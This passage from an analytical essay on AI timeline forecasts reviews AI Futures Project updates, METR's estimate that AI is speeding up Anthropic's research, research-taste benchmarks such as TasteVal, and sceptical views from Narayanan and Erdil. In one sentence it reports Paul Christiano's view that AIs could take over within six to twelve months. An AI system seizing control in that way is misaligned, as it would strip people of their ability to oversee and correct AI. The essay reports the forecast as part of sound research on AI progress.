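| Davidson (2023) | Brain-based training computation | Tasks in AI software and hardware research | AGI in 2040 |
| GATE (2025) | Brain-based training computation | Tasks in AI software and hardware research | AGI in 2034 |
| AI Futures Model (December 2025) | Time horizons, extended into the future | Coding, then research taste | Full automation of coding in late 2030, with Eli Lifland's settings |

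Lifland, one of the model's creators, moved his own date for automated coding to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. The model has no separate term for data and assumes data improve in proportion to algorithms. It also leaves out automation in the rest of the economy. This model, too, therefore mostly lacks the loop central to Karnofsky's account, in which customers supply money and experience.

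Some inputs to these forecasts are personal judgments. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because time horizons were growing faster. He had also cut the time horizon he thought necessary for automated coding, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

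By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it wasn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, by finding how quickly the part of the speed-up multiplier above 1 doubles. If AI makes programmers three times as fast, that part is 2. After four doublings it would be 32, making programmers 33 times as fast. They also began using AI companies' revenue as a measure of AI's ability, which brought one part of the integration account into the forecast.

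### The forecasts of November 2026

Three months later, the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They defined this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast in the group, and he gave only a 50% chance of such an AI arriving before 2029. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

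Lifland and colleagues' most important evidence was METR's study of Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining the performance of released and unreleased models, the company's computation and staffing, and surveys of its employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the speedup. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the effects of the different causes multiply, AI alone would account for a speedup of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used.

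The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Outsiders can't check it properly because, as METR disclosed, some information was redacted.

Lifland and colleagues turned this evidence into dates in several ways:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
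| Extend the speed-up that workers report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend how much faster research gets with each gain in general ability | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree well, but the methods behind them share much of their evidence. Most methods start from METR's estimate or from what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. The earliest date, in February, also comes from a small and unusual set of simulations, because before METR's study even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of this large error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also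 required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later.

The group's earlier record is also mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on their measurable predictions was about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and they raised that estimate to about 75% in July. They estimate that AI's contribution to research speed is now five months ahead of the scenario.

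Under the bottleneck formula, a 1.7-fold speed-up does not determine how much research work is left to automate. AI could be doing about 42% of sequential research work 100 times as fast, or 62% of it only three times as fast. In the first case, further speed-up depends almost entirely on automating more of the other 58%, which likely includes the hardest parts of research. In the second, better models could speed up research considerably without taking on any new tasks.

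Other forecasters reacted similarly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is AI progress at twice the fastest pace ever sustained before. She had not worked on METR's study or seen the redacted parts. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thought AIs could take over within six to twelve months.

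### Research taste

These forecasts depend heavily on whether AI can learn to choose experiments well, since coding is no longer the main obstacle. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill in October, using eight open-ended AI research tasks, such as choosing which documents to train a small language model on. The model being tested designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for everyone, ran the experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Twenty-four experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same conditions, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt on each task as the standard.

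Each model received a multiplier for how much computation it saved. A model gets a multiplier of 2 if it takes 20 hours to reach a result that took the expert 40. Claude Opus 5.5 got the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since.

The quality of the final results, relative to the expert's score, doubled about every 15 months throughout, with no acceleration. The two findings are compatible because late in a run even a small improvement usually takes many hours, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of computation. That saving is valuable in itself to a company whose researchers are waiting for chips, but it is weaker evidence that AI will find things people wouldn't have found.

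Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. They had a model classify 540 submissions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so combining known methods may be the best strategy when there are 40 hours of computation and a clear score to improve.

That clear score is the main reason for caution. In a variant of four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so models had to work out what counted as progress. The multipliers fell by half or more, although with so few tasks this could be chance. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. But an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with more than $9,000 for an expert, so a company could afford to give the model far more computation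 and reasoning time.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into the AI Futures Model, the probability of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. These results assume that the recent trend continues and that the skills they didn't measure, such as deciding which problems are worth solving, improve just as fast. They again found a bottleneck when they used an economic model of AI research. With research fully automated, progress sustained itself over most of the plausible range. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

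Several other tests suggest that choosing problems is lagging behind. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, on pairs where experienced researchers had strong views. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% expected from another human researcher and 50% from guessing. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals that models wrote from the literature of 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar's published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

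The first two tests reward agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. Still, Baig et al. and Hall and Myers found weaknesses in the skill that TasteVal doesn't cover. If that skill improves more slowly, the AI Futures Model will give dates that are too early, because it treats research taste as one quantity.

### Why some forecasters still expect decades

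In a July 2026 talk published by AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the industrial revolution. But he thought the decades-long reorganisation of work had barely started, even in software.

Narayanan divides a software engineer's work into deciding what to build, writing the code and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the job before AI. By the bottleneck formula, doing that third instantly makes the whole job only 1.5 times as fast, and he thinks the other two parts may be growing. Medicine has a similar problem, since clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years.

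He also objects to treating the automation of AI research as a milestone from which everything else follows. An AI that builds its successor might only be testing thousands of small adjustments, or it might be replacing the creativity of the worldwide research community. Neither would give it humanlike ability in every field or change how a hospital is organised. He expects AI to improve quickly in ways that a program can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much more slowly in creativity.

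METR's finding, published four months later, is consistent with this because it concerns progress on well-defined tasks inside one AI company, where Narayanan expected fast improvement. But he said his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave self-improving AI as an example. The forecasters at the AI Futures Project think such a discontinuity is about to happen. They and Narayanan could both be right for a while, if AI research ran many times faster while most workplaces changed little.

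Ege Erdil's 2025 case for timelines of several decades cites a different bottleneck, the computation that automated researchers would need for experiments. He doubted that algorithmic progress would soon become ten times faster, and a 1.7-fold speed-up is well short of that. His argument implies that the gains will level off, at about fivefold in Epoch AI's illustration. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI companies passed a fivefold speed-up without a matching increase in chips, that would be strong evidence against Erdil's argument. A speed-up that stalled at twofold or threefold would support it.

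### What to watch

Forecasters who expect a decisive training run should track the size of the largest runs and how much of the training rewards success on long tasks, while those who expect gradual integration should track how widely customers pay for AI, what share of tasks it does and how fast research is progressing.

| Signal | What would support the account | Recent evidence |
|---|---|---|
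| **Single-run account** | | |
| Size of the largest runs | Important abilities appear only in much larger runs | Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Rewards on long tasks | Models can run long projects only after practising on tasks that last months | Companies don't publish this |
| **Integration account** | | |
| Breadth of paid use | Revenue grows in many occupations, and the systems in use get broader | Revenue is growing fast, with much of the recent jump from coding |
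| Share of tasks | The share rises steadily across many kinds of work | Anthropic has published figures for its own research |
| Speed of research | Research speeds up as AI takes over more of its tasks | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic |

Revenue is the easiest of these to follow, but it is also easy to misread. Its growth has sped up since 2024, but Todd (2026) pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that much of the acceleration came from the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. In late 2025 the AI Futures Project extended revenue growth of 4.1-fold a year and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admitted this was somewhat silly, since every earlier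 technology boom had levelled off. Total revenue also doesn't measure how many occupations it comes from. A tenfold increase in revenue from programmers would support Karnofsky's account less than a smaller increase spread over nurses, accountants and engineers.

The share of tasks done by AI is more informative if the list of tasks stays fixed and includes the ones AI does badly. Otherwise a company can report that AI does 90% of the work when people still spend most of their time on the other 10%. It would help to know how many hours people spend on each part of a project before and after AI takes over some of it.

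Without those figures, research speed isn't enough to tell the two accounts apart. A sudden jump after a new model's release would fit both the decisive run that Cotra's model assumed and gradual automation. Under the bottleneck formula, research goes from about 17 times its original speed to 50 times when AI's share of the work rises only from 95% to 99%.
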